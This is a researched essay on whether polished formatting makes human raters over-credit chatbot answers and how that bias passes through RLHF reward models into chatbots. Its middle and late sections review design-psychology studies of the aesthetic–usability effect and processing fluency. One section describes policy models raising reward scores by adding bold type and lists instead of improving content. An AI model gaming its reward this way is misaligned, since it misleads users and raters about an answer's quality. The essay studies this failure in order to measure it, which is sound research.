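# Do polished-looking answers win undeserved credit from human raters, and how far does this distort reward models?

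## The question and the ideas it rests on

Developers train chatbots partly on human choices. They show a person two answers to the same question, record which one the person prefers, and use many thousands of these records to steer the chatbot towards the kind of answer people prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on the quality of those choices. One worry is that people may give a well-presented answer more credit than its content deserves.

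Someone who asks why the Moon has phases might get two answers. One is a plain paragraph saying that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that people on Earth see more or less of the lit half as the Moon circles the Earth. The other has a heading, the words "Earth's shadow" in bold, and a tidy list in which the shadow covers all of the Moon at new moon, half of it at half moon and none of it at full moon. Only the plain paragraph is right, because the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not the phases.

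Suppose a rater (a person who scores or compares model answers) picks the formatted answer. The choice alone doesn't show why. The rater may have taken the tidy list as a sign of knowledge. The rater may also have already believed the shadow theory, which is a common mistake, and would then have picked it in plain prose too. Or the rater may have had no view about the Moon and found the list easier to read. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs a content-matched pair, which is two answers that say the same thing and differ in only one feature of style. If raters call the shadow theory correct more often with a heading and a list than without them, the formatting is responsible.

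The suspicion has a precedent in design research. In what is called the aesthetic–usability effect, people judge better-looking designs to be easier to use. Researchers at Hitachi reported it in 1995 from a study of cash-machine screens, and some later experiments found it even between devices that worked identically. With chatbots, the quality being judged is correctness or usefulness rather than ease of use, so the effect may not carry over.

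### How a choice becomes a training signal

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, presents a three-stage pipeline as standard. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the usual example. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison is a preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt the rater preferred.

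For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two possible replies. They could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Each remaining label is therefore a single bit, which records which reply the rater preferred but not why. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists what that bit has to stand for, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste. Lambert also points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

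The next stage turns the labels into a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". Analysts of public votes on chatbots have extended it with terms for style.

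Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two scores differ by one point, the penalty is about 0.31 when the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and about 1.31 when the rater rejected it. Over many thousands of comparisons, this makes the scores depend on any feature of the text that helps predict the choices. If winning answers contain lists more often than losing ones do, and nothing else in the text accounts for the difference, then giving answers with lists a higher score lowers the total penalty, whether raters found lists convenient or took them as a sign of truth.

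In the last stage developers train the policy model, which is the chatbot itself. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage and no human labels at all, so the reward model stood in for the raters throughout. They also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the policy model drifted from its starting point:

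reward = r − β log(π/π₀)

In this expression, r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the policy model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy model can move from the starting model to raise its score.

Developers now run the loop repeatedly, with fresh labels and new reward models. Some of the labels come from an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater. Lambert writes in the RLHF book that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. An LLM judge's label can reflect a preference for formatting even when no person made a mistake.

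Human labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Random disagreement largely averages out over a big dataset, but a bias that most raters share does not, so a slight shared preference for polish could matter more than a lot of carelessness.

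### What a rater takes in, and when

"Polish" here covers three things. Fluent prose is grammatical, smooth, well-phrased text. Formatting means marks within the text, such as headings, bold type, lists and emojis. Layout is the visual arrangement of content on the screen, including tables, spacing and generated pages. Length and confident tone often accompany polish but are separate features, since an answer can be long or confident without being polished. Studies that lump these features together cannot show which one influenced raters. By contrast, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, treated length, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative tone separately.

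Raters can see an answer's formatting, layout and length before reading it, but they need to read at least a sentence or two to judge its fluency and confidence. Checking correctness usually takes the most work and sometimes requires a search outside the answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, argue that raters look for shortcuts and so rely on surface properties rather than facts that take effort to check. Their annotators agreed more closely on whether an answer had refused the request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

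Raters do stop reading early. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked the mouse movements of 300 people as they compared pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly near the end. People who read less did not disagree with each other more, which could mean that they had read enough or that they all used the same shortcut. The text was blurred until the mouse passed over it, so the experiment shows where people stop reading but very little about what they take in at a glance.

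*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary conditions by leaving the text visible. It used webcams to follow the gaze of 59 crowdworkers as they judged chatbot answers. The workers focused mostly on the early part of an answer, and some barely read at all. The researchers had told the chatbots, at random, to reply in bullet points, but whether a chatbot got this instruction did not help predict which answer a worker preferred. This is only weak evidence that raters don't strongly favor lists, because the analysis used the instruction rather than the bullets that appeared on the screen.

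### Liking polish and over-crediting it

A rater can have good reason to prefer a well-formatted answer. In an appendix to the RLHF book, Lambert defends style as closely tied to the information it presents, and gives two answers to the question of what RLHF is. One, from a model before preference training, is four paragraphs of prose. The other, from a model after that training, has numbered points and bold labels and, in Lambert's judgement, contains similar information. A reader looking for the section on challenges will find it faster in the formatted version, which seems a rational reason to choose it.

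Over-crediting, by contrast, is the error of judging an answer more correct or more useful than it is because of its polish. This error is fairly easy to define for correctness, since a heading cannot make it true that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases. It is harder to define for usefulness, because a numbered list can make a recipe more useful, and a rater who credits the recipe for that is right to do so. The rater over-credits it only by judging it more helpful than it is, and few studies directly measure how much an answer helps.

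The choice of yardstick can hide the error entirely. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of LLM judges, two people compared 30 pairs in which one side had markdown formatting (the plain-text code for headings, bold type and lists). They favoured the formatted side in 57% of their verdicts, and the study counted as bias a systematic preference that human readers do not share. That is a sensible way to catch a machine with odd tastes. But it makes human taste the standard, so a mistake that people and machines had in common would count as no bias at all. (With so few pairs, the 57% is also compatible with no human preference either way.)

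Bai and colleagues report a case that looks more like over-crediting. Their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. The researchers had told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", though they did not expect much fact-checking. The case is only suggestive because the answers were not matched for content, so those with dead links may have been better in other respects. A link also suggests that an answer has a source, so it is more than decoration.

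### The four links in the strong claim

The strong claim is that polish misleads raters and makes chatbots worse as a result. This requires four things: polish makes answers seem more correct to raters, this error reaches the preference labels, the reward model learns it from those labels, and training magnifies it. Each needs its own evidence, because any one can hold or fail without the others. If raters simply like polish, that preference can pass from the labels to the reward model and then to the chatbot without anyone being misled. We would expect to see a chatbot that puts everything in bullet points whether raters were misled or just liked the formatting.

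To show that polish makes answers seem more correct, an experimenter has to ask people to judge correctness, using pairs of answers that differ in polish but not content, and whose correctness is known. Asking which answer they prefer is not enough.

Whether the error reaches the labels depends on what raters are told to prioritise. A rater might think the formatted answer is more likely to be right and still choose the plain one because it is shorter. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same misjudgement could have had different effects in the two settings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set and found that when only one of the two answers was in list form, that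 answer had won 65.5% of the time. The answers with lists may also have been better, so counting features in the finished labels isn't enough to tell whether the raters were wrong.

A reward model's preferences can also differ from people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list structure or jargon, and compared human choices with a reward model's. Averaged over five features, having more of the feature had a slight negative correlation with being chosen by people (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with being chosen by the reward model (+0.36). So a reward model's preference for a feature is poor evidence that people share it, let alone that the feature has fooled them. An error found among raters may also never show up in the reward model's scores if the labels contain better clues to what raters want.

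Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect magnification. A policy model can add bold type much more easily than it can improve what it says, so training it for a higher score will tend to increase formatting. In their view, this causes trouble even if raters genuinely like formatting. The penalty for drifting from the starting model counteracts this tendency, and new labels from raters who have tired of bullet points may do so too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a different source of error, changes in a rater's state during the work, similarly passes through the reward model into later training. Testing for magnification means measuring how much polish the chatbot uses before and after training, and checking whether the increase exceeds what the raters' own preferences would justify.

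## Experiments on whether attractive interfaces seem easier to use

### Cash machines that nobody used

In a Hitachi study of cash machines, *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, Kurosu and Kashimura (1995) set out to learn whether the features that make a screen easy to use also make it look easy to use. They asked 26 people, including interface designers, engineers and secretaries, to arrange the same graphical elements into a layout for a cash machine. Then 252 people rated the 26 layouts on how beautiful they were and how easy they looked to use. Kurosu and Kashimura used "apparent usability" for how easy a machine looks to use and "inherent usability" for how easy it actually is to use.

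Beauty and apparent usability had a correlation of 0.589, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Kurosu and Kashimura also interviewed the people who had made the layouts and identified seven features meant to help users, such as grouping related buttons and placing them in the order of the task. Six of the seven correlated less strongly with apparent usability than beauty did. But nobody used the machines, so the study didn't measure speed or errors, and inherent usability here meant following sensible design rules.

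Tractinsky (1997), in *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability*, repeated the Japanese study in Israel with three experiments and again found very high correlations. The name "aesthetic–usability effect" came later, from the design handbook *Universal Principles of Design, Revised and Updated*, which adopted it for convenience.

A correlation of this kind can't show that beauty makes a machine look easy to use. Suppose one layout has its number keys in a neat block and another has them scattered. The neat layout is probably better looking, and it may well be easier to use, in which case people who rate it highly on both are right. The influence could also run the other way, with people finding a layout attractive because they can see how it works. Monk and Lelos (2007), in *Changing only the aesthetic features of a product*, add that the raters had little to go on except looks, since they were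 judging from pictures. To get further, researchers had to let people use the machine, and to change its looks without changing how it worked.

### Letting people use the machine

Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, turned nine of the Japanese layouts into a working computer simulation and recruited 132 engineering students to use it. Earlier raters had found three of the layouts attractive, three unattractive and three in between. Each student first rated every layout from 1 to 10 for beauty, ease of use and the amount of information on the screen.

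The researchers then gave each student a single layout, chosen by the student's own ratings. Each student in the high-beauty group got the layout they had rated most beautiful, and students in the medium and low groups got layouts they had rated accordingly. The researchers excluded eight students whose ratings of their most and least beautiful layouts differed by three points or less, which left 124 students.

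After some practice, the students in each group were randomly assigned to a good machine or a bad one. The bad machine added delays averaging nine seconds per task, had buttons that did nothing on the first press, and blocked a shortcut in one task. The students were told to complete 11 tasks, such as checking a balance or withdrawing cash, as quickly as possible. They took 23.5 seconds per task on the good machine and 37.5 on the bad one. They then rated their machine again.

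Students' ratings of beauty and ease of use had a correlation of 0.66 before they used the machines and 0.71 afterwards. Students with more beautiful layouts rated their machines easier to use, even after adjusting for how easy they had expected them to be. Whether the machine worked properly had no statistically significant effect on these ratings. Students with unattractive or middling layouts rated the faulty machine slightly lower than the working one, but students with beautiful layouts did not.

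Tractinsky and colleagues had included the question about the amount of information to find out whether students would simply rate a beautiful layout higher on everything. Beauty had a weak negative correlation with the amount of information before use (−0.26) and almost none afterwards (−0.02), so the students were not giving the same number for every question. This is weaker evidence on whether a good impression of one quality raises ratings of others, because more information on a cash machine's screen isn't obviously better.

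Choosing layouts by the students' own ratings ensured that each student found the machine as beautiful or ugly as the experiment required. But students usually expected the layout they found most beautiful to be easy to use as well. Expected ease averaged about 7.3 out of 10 in the high-beauty group and 3.6 in the low-beauty group. The researchers adjusted for this gap, but they had measured expectations with a single question, and an adjustment based on a rough measure usually leaves part of a gap in place. Some of the apparent effect of beauty may therefore come from students sticking to their first guess about ease.

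Monk and Lelos object instead that the attractive layouts may really have been easier to use. But students took the same time with beautiful layouts as with ugly ones, and made no fewer mistakes.

It is still odd that an extra 14 seconds per task had so little effect on the ratings, though each student used only one machine and some may have thought the delays were normal for a cash machine. After use, ratings of beauty fell in the high-beauty group and rose in the other two, which Tractinsky and colleagues compared to learning to love the one you're with. The method of choosing layouts would produce part of this pattern even if students' opinions hadn't changed. A student's highest of nine ratings is likely to be a little too high by chance, so a second rating of the same layout will tend to be lower.

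### Changing only the appearance

Monk and Lelos used can openers to separate the effect of appearance from that of function. They bought two of each of four models and painted them so that one of each pair looked better than the other. The attractive versions mostly had red handles and the unattractive ones a blotchy pea green. The colour is unlikely to affect how a can opener cuts.

In the first experiment, 20 students each got either the four attractive openers or the four unattractive ones, so nobody could compare the two versions of a model. The students tried their openers on empty tins and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each was easy to use. The attractive openers averaged 3.13 and the unattractive ones 2.53. Because the two versions were meant to differ only in their paint, this is much better evidence that looks influence judgements of ease than any correlation between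 ratings.

The effect was less reliable among older people. In the second experiment, 32 visitors to a drop-in centre for the over-60s rated the openers before and after using them. The attractive versions scored 2.98 for ease against 2.87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paint also had less effect on how attractive this group found the openers, perhaps because Monk and Lelos had chosen the colours with students' help. In a third experiment, they asked 32 new visitors only about ease of use, without mentioning looks. The attractive openers scored significantly higher, 3.08 against 2.80, so the effect does not depend on asking people about beauty.

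The experiments also suggest how a third factor can make ratings of beauty and ease of use rise together. The students rated the expensive ergonomic opener highest for both looks and ease of use, while the older visitors rated the cheapest and simplest one highest for both. Monk and Lelos suggest that the older visitors preferred the opener they already knew. If so, familiarity raised both ratings, and a researcher who saw only the correlation might have attributed all of it to beauty.

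Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) found the effect with mobile phones. They gave each adolescent one of two phones that worked identically, only one of which was designed to look appealing. After some typical tasks, those with the appealing phone rated it more usable. They also completed the tasks faster, which makes it harder to say their judgement was wrong.

### Credit that an attractive design has earned

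If people work better with an attractive design, they are right, at least up to a point, to call it more usable. Usability is supposed to be about the user's performance, and users were faster with the attractive phone even though its functions gave them no advantage.

Researchers have pooled the evidence on real performance twice. In *Visual Aesthetics and Performance*, Thielsch, Scharfen and colleagues (2019) combined 25 studies with 3,025 participants. They included only studies that measured performance objectively and controlled for differences in function. People did slightly better with attractive designs, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). This means that the average user of an attractive design does better than about 55% of the users of an unattractive one, where 50% would mean no benefit.

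The researchers estimated that the true effect varies between settings around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the true effects follow a bell curve, attractive design makes performance worse in roughly a quarter of settings. The benefit was clearer for accuracy (0.17) than for speed (0.06), and clearer for software and mobile devices than for websites, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Small studies with large effects were somewhat over-represented, possibly because small studies with disappointing results were never published, so the true average may be a little below 0.12.

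A larger meta-analysis by Schlamann, Nestler and Thielsch followed in 2026. The University of Wuppertal's *Aesthetics as a performance booster* (2026) reports that it covers 31 studies with 18,794 participants and finds a "small to medium" benefit, significantly stronger than the 2019 estimate. The university's announcement gives no figure for the benefit, but by the usual convention a small effect is 0.2 and a medium one 0.5, so the phrase suggests a value between them. The researchers included only studies whose participants had noticed the difference in attractiveness, which is reasonable because a design that nobody finds attractive can't test the idea. They found no evidence that attractive design generally harms performance, but results differed clearly between studies.

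Some of that variation may depend on how much help people need. Thielsch, Scharfen and colleagues point to an experiment in which an attractive design improved performance only where usability was poor. Similarly, Reppa, Playfoot and McDougall (2008), in *Visual aesthetic appeal speeds processing of complex but not simple icons*, found that when people searched for a target icon among others, visual appeal helped them find complex icons faster but made no difference for simple ones. But Thielsch, Haines and Flacke (2019), in *Experimental investigation on the effects of website aesthetics on user performance*, found no significant effect of aesthetics on either accuracy or response time.

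More of the credit given to attractive interfaces may be earned, depending on how usability is defined. The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines it by how effectively and efficiently people can reach their goals, and how satisfied they are in doing so. By that definition, a machine that people enjoy using more is somewhat more usable even if they're no faster with it. A critic of the cash-machine students would have to show that by "ease of use" they meant speed or effort rather than a pleasant experience.

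To tell how much of a higher usability rating is undeserved, an experimenter has to measure performance in the same study and compare it with the ratings. In the cash-machine experiment, beauty raised the ratings but didn't change completion times, so speed can't justify the increase. In the phone experiment, people worked faster on the more attractive phone, which justifies some of the difference in ratings, but it's unclear how much.

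### When looks made no difference

Other experiments have not found the effect. Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Is beautiful really usable?*, built four versions of an online clothing shop by combining an attractive or unattractive design with good or poor usability. Each of 80 participants used only one version. They rated the shop after seeing a screenshot for ten seconds, and again after finding several items and putting them in the shopping cart. Participants did not rate the attractive shops as easier to use either time.

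Instead, poor usability made a shop seem less beautiful after people had used it, and the results suggest that frustration was the reason. In *Is beautiful usable?*, a post on the experiment, co-author Bargas-Avila (2012) concluded that people could tell whether a shop was usable "no matter how nice it looked". The experiment was small for such a broad conclusion. With 40 people using attractive shops and 40 using unattractive ones, the researchers would have missed a real effect of appearance of half a standard deviation about four times in ten.

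The reverse effect is another possible reason why ratings of beauty and ease were correlated after use in the older results. It doesn't explain the cash-machine experiment, though, where the bad machine had no significant effect on rated beauty. The two experiments may have differed because the bad shop was more annoying than the bad machine. People may overlook a slow machine that still gives them their money, but be less forgiving of a shop where they struggle to find anything. Tuch and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where usability differs strongly and attractiveness differs by a medium to large amount.

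A later experiment, *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* (2019), found no influence in either direction. Researchers built four versions of a website for patients of an imaginary medical practice. The attractive versions had colour, graphics and less clutter. The versions with poor usability had small text, unclear menu labels and pages that took extra clicks to reach. On four consecutive days, 117 crowdworkers looked up a test result, found out what a patient owed and booked an appointment. After each task, they filled in a standard ten-question usability scale.

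Good usability clearly raised these scores, but attractiveness had no detectable effect on them. Poor usability did not make the site seem uglier either. The researchers had expected looks to influence the scores at first and then to matter less, but they found no sign of this.

Ratings of beauty and ease still tended to go together. On the first day, the correlation between the usability scores and one of the beauty scales ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 across the four versions. The researchers suspect that some people give high marks on every scale and others low marks, which would create a correlation even if nobody's view of the site's looks affected their view of its usability. The same habit could have raised the 0.71 correlation that Tractinsky and colleagues found after use, but it could not have produced the can-opener result, which compares the average ratings of two groups.

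This experiment in effect compared an ugly website with an average one. In a preliminary survey, people rated the attractive versions only 5.26 out of 10 for attractiveness, against 2.24 for the unattractive ones. A beautiful website might have had more effect.

### From a first glance to real use

The clearest contrast between judging a website by sight and judging it after use comes from *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* (Thielsch et al., 2015). In this experiment, 57 students saw screenshots of ten real German websites for 0.05, 0.5 and 10 seconds, and rated each website's usability after each viewing. They then carried out a task on each working website, rated its usability again, and rated its beauty at the end of the session.

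The table gives the correlations across the ten websites. For task completion, a positive number means students answered more questions correctly on the websites they had rated as more usable.

| When students rated usability | With rated beauty | With usability rated after use | With task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 0.05 seconds | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| After 0.5 seconds | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
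| After 10 seconds | 0.84 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| After using the website | 0.05 | – | 0.62 |

Usability judgements from a screenshot closely matched beauty ratings but barely predicted how the website would work in use. Looking 200 times longer did not make the judgements more accurate. Once the students had used the websites, their judgements followed their success at the tasks, and the link with beauty almost disappeared. Since they rated beauty last, after using the websites, the reverse effect from the online shop should have appeared here as a link between beauty and usability judgements after use, but it did not.

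These correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten websites. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so there could still be a sizeable link between beauty and usability after use that the study failed to detect. The high correlations for screenshots have the same weakness as those for the original cash machines. Thielsch and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the same visual cues to judge both beauty and ease of use.

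The case for a strong effect at first sight therefore rests more on correlations than its reputation suggests. Tuch and colleagues deliberately varied a shop's looks and found no effect on ratings made before use. The can-opener experiment does support an effect. The older visitors who rated only ease of use gave the attractive openers higher marks across two rounds, one of them before use, and the researchers had varied attractiveness only through paint.

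Experience with a product may weaken the effect. Li (2021) had 50 people complete eight tasks online. Attractive design influenced both their usability ratings and their performance at first, but both effects faded after several tasks. On the first day of the experiment with the patients' website, looks affected how often people completed tasks correctly, got them wrong or gave up, but not over the four days combined. Looks never had a detectable effect on usability ratings there, so that experiment can't show how long such an effect lasts.

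Also, using a product corrects a first impression only if the user can tell when something has gone wrong. On the patients' website, people finished a task by clicking a button, and nobody told them whether their answer was right. Over the four days, those using the versions with poor usability gave up less often and gave wrong answers more often, yet usability scores rose. The researchers think the scores depended on whether people believed they had succeeded, even if their answers were wrong.

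Judging from the interface experiments, polish should influence people comparing chatbot answers most when they judge by looking, and have a weaker and less certain influence when they put an answer to use. People who run a chatbot's code will often find out that it doesn't work, but those who read the false claim that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the Moon can finish the answer feeling well informed, because nothing happens to reveal the mistake.

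## Why beauty might sway judgement, and where chatbot answers differ from interfaces

Whether the interface results carry over to chatbot answers depends on why looks sometimes influence judgement. Tractinsky and colleagues suggested three explanations for why attractive cash machines seemed easier to use: a halo effect, a stereotype that links good looks with good function, and a better mood. They had not designed the experiment to distinguish between these. Research on how people judge truth adds a fourth, processing fluency, which is the felt ease of taking something in. If the effect comes from mood, a tidy list may do little for one of two answers that a rater reads side by side. If it comes from having learned that careful makers attend to both looks and function, the same list could count for a lot.

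### The halo effect

In a halo effect, a good impression of one quality raises a person's ratings of others. Beauty is a likely source because it is often the first thing people notice about a stranger, and it affects how they interpret what they learn afterwards. Raters also see an answer's formatting before they read a word. A halo that affected every rating would lead them to rate a polished answer as more correct, more helpful, more honest and less harmful. If polish improved only some of these ratings, that would be evidence against such a broad halo.

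The halo effect of physical attractiveness varies with the trait being judged. A review by Eagly and colleagues, cited by Tractinsky and colleagues, found that good looks had a strong effect on judgements of social competence, a weaker one on judgements of intellectual competence, and none on judgements of integrity.

Judging whether an answer is correct is probably most like judging a person's intellectual competence, because raters normally take a false statement about the Moon as a mistake rather than a lie. That would suggest polish has a modest effect on ratings of correctness. A rater who suspects a chatbot of inventing its sources is judging something more like integrity, on which the review suggests beauty has no effect. Social competence is closer to being pleasant to deal with, which some raters may count as helpfulness. So if the halo effect works on answers as it does on people,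 polish should raise ratings of helpfulness more than ratings of correctness.

The comparison is loose, though, because the layout of an answer is part of the work being judged, while a person's face is no evidence of how carefully they work.

### Guessing what cannot be seen

People often use what they can see to guess at what they can't. In *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty*, Hassenzahl and Monk (2010) treated judgements of usability as guesses of this kind. They reviewed 25 correlations between beauty and usability ratings and found that they varied widely. They then analysed four data sets that also included ratings of how good each product was overall. When they controlled for these overall ratings, the correlation between beauty and usability disappeared. Among people who thought equally well of a product, those who found it more beautiful did not tend to find it more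 usable.

They suggest that looks shape a person's overall opinion, which the person then uses to infer whatever they don't know about usability. Van Schaik, Hassenzahl and Ling (2012), in *User-Experience from an Inference Perspective*, found support for a similar model in three studies of websites, including after people had used them. But analysing ratings can't establish which opinion came first. Someone might equally find a website easy to use, conclude that it is good, and then judge its design more favourably.

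If raters treat answers as Hassenzahl and Monk think people treat products, they first like the polished answer and then assume it is correct. This order matters for preference labels because showing raters that the answer was wrong might change their opinion of its accuracy without changing which answer they choose.

A rater may also infer correctness directly, having learned that polish and correctness tend to go together. This can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose that half of all human-written answers to some kind of question are correct, and that the writers polish 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, because people who check their facts often take care over presentation too. Out of 100 answers, 40 are correct and polished, and 20 are wrong and polished. A polished answer is therefore correct 40 times out of 60:

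P(correct | polished) = (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Seeing the polish should raise a rater's belief that the answer is correct from 50% to 67%. Seeing a plain answer should lower it to 25%, because only 10 of the 40 plain answers are correct.

Now suppose that a chatbot is also right half the time but polishes 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Polish is no longer evidence of correctness, so a polished answer has a 50% chance of being right. A rater who still relies on the rates learned from human writers will put that chance at 67%. The same rater will underestimate the few plain answers, giving them a 25% chance, but the average estimate across all answers will still be too high, at 62.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a rater can give too much credit by reasoning soundly from out-of-date rates.

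If this is how raters think, they should give polish less weight as they learn that chatbots polish everything, and whenever they have better evidence. The explanation would be less plausible if looks kept their influence when people had better evidence, or if an attractive design influenced people who saw it but not people who were only told about it.

Crolic, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Product Aesthetics on Consumer Inference Making*, found signs of both. They asked people to guess a product's hidden features, which is closer to judging an answer's correctness than rating ease of use is. In one experiment, 227 students compared two smartphones, one of which had better specifications on two listed features, and then guessed a missing specification, such as camera resolution. When the weaker phone was better on a third technical feature, 34.5% of students guessed that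 it would also be better on the missing one, compared with 56.9% when its advantage was a more attractive design.

The effect also appeared when people had a reason to guess correctly. At Oxford's business school, 74 students and staff guessed which of two kettles had more temperature settings, knowing that a correct guess would enter them in a draw for a £50 gift card. One kettle boiled faster and kept water hot for longer, but the other looked better. Among people who saw only sketches, 58% chose the kettle that performed better, compared with 29% of those who saw the real kettles. This comparison is less clean than the one in the smartphone experiment, because real kettles give people information besides their looks and the researchers ran the two conditions on different days.

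Their cookware experiment is the main evidence against learned inference as a full explanation. People guessed the maximum temperature that two sets of pans could withstand, one of which had a better non-stick coating and thicker metal. When this better-made set was also the more attractive one, people guessed that it could withstand about 123°F more than the other. When it was the less attractive one, the gap was still 95°F if people read the sets' attractiveness scores (6.2 out of 10 for the better-made set and 7.9 for the other), but only 32°F if they saw pictures. Someone applying a rule that attractive pans are well made should have been able to apply it to the scores as well.

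This doesn't rule out inference, because a gap of 1.7 points may seem small on paper. The researchers also excluded 63 people who disagreed with the majority about which set looked better, which probably made the pictures seem more influential than they would with everyone included.

In another of their experiments, some people learned that the better-looking of two laptops came from "Dream Design" and the other from "Ultimate Engineering". This reduced the influence of looks but did not remove it. Telling raters that a chatbot formats everything nicely might likewise help only partly.

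### A better mood

The design writer Don Norman proposed that attractive products put people in a good mood, which makes them more flexible and less bothered by problems, while a bad mood makes them dwell on details. Schrepp, Otten and colleagues (2020), in *What Causes the Dependency between Perceived Aesthetics and Perceived Usability?*, object that this doesn't explain why a usable design can also seem more beautiful. That objection seems too strong, because frustration is a kind of bad mood, and Tuch and colleagues suggested that people found a bad online shop less beautiful because it frustrated them.

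If polish works by improving raters' mood, a pleasant-looking chatbot answer should make them more forgiving of its errors. But when raters compare two answers side by side, a good mood should make them more lenient towards both, so polish should have a larger effect when they score answers one at a time. An equally large effect in comparisons would count against this explanation, as would finding that cheering raters up in some other way left their judgements unchanged.

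People saw both kettles at once and still favoured the attractive one. A general good mood can't explain that, though a pleasant feeling about that particular kettle could. Preference labels also come from comparisons, so mood is the least likely of the four explanations to account for a bias towards polished answers. A good mood might still make raters less careful with every answer they read.

### Processing fluency and judged truth

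Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to the reader, which is different from how fluent the prose is. A reader may struggle with an elegant paragraph about quantum field theory but easily follow a clumsy sentence about making tea.

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, lists five things people consider when deciding whether to believe a claim: whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether there is evidence for it, whether other people accept it, and whether its source is credible. People can examine each of these with some effort, or go by how easy the claim is to take in. Schwarz argues that ease favours acceptance on all five and also makes things look more appealing. If so, an answer that is easy to take in can seem both more beautiful and more true, without either impression causing the other.

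This explanation predicts that making an answer easier to read will make it seem more correct, whether or not raters find it attractive. Elaborate formatting that slows readers down should make an answer seem less correct. The clearest evidence against the explanation would be a change that made answers easier to read without making their claims seem truer.

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) provided the original evidence. Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the chance rate, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

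Later attempts to show that easy-to-read text seems truer have been less successful. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies based on a 2008 experiment, which had suggested that a statement seems truer when the text suddenly switches from hard to easy to read. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier. But neither the contrast nor an unexpected switch affected how true the statements seemed. After combining their results with earlier ones, the researchers concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

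A reported effect of wording has held up no better. In 2010, Hansen and Wänke found that people were more likely to believe trivia statements with concrete verbs. For example, the false statement "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed truer than an equally false version saying the play "is by" Dickens. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, but only 46 people took part. In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019), Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment once in person and once online, with about five times as many people and a plan published in advance. They found differences of 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. Hansen and Wänke thought concrete verbs worked by creating a vivid image, so this isn't purely a test of fluency. Still, the result is a reason not to expect much from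 small changes in phrasing.

Rhyme is another feature of wording that seems to affect belief. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) found that people judged "Woes unite foes" to be more accurate than "Woes unite enemies", even though they found the two equally easy to understand. Their second paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), reported that cautioning people reduced the effect. Rhyme is very different from a bulleted list, but these experiments at least compared statements with matched content and asked about accuracy.

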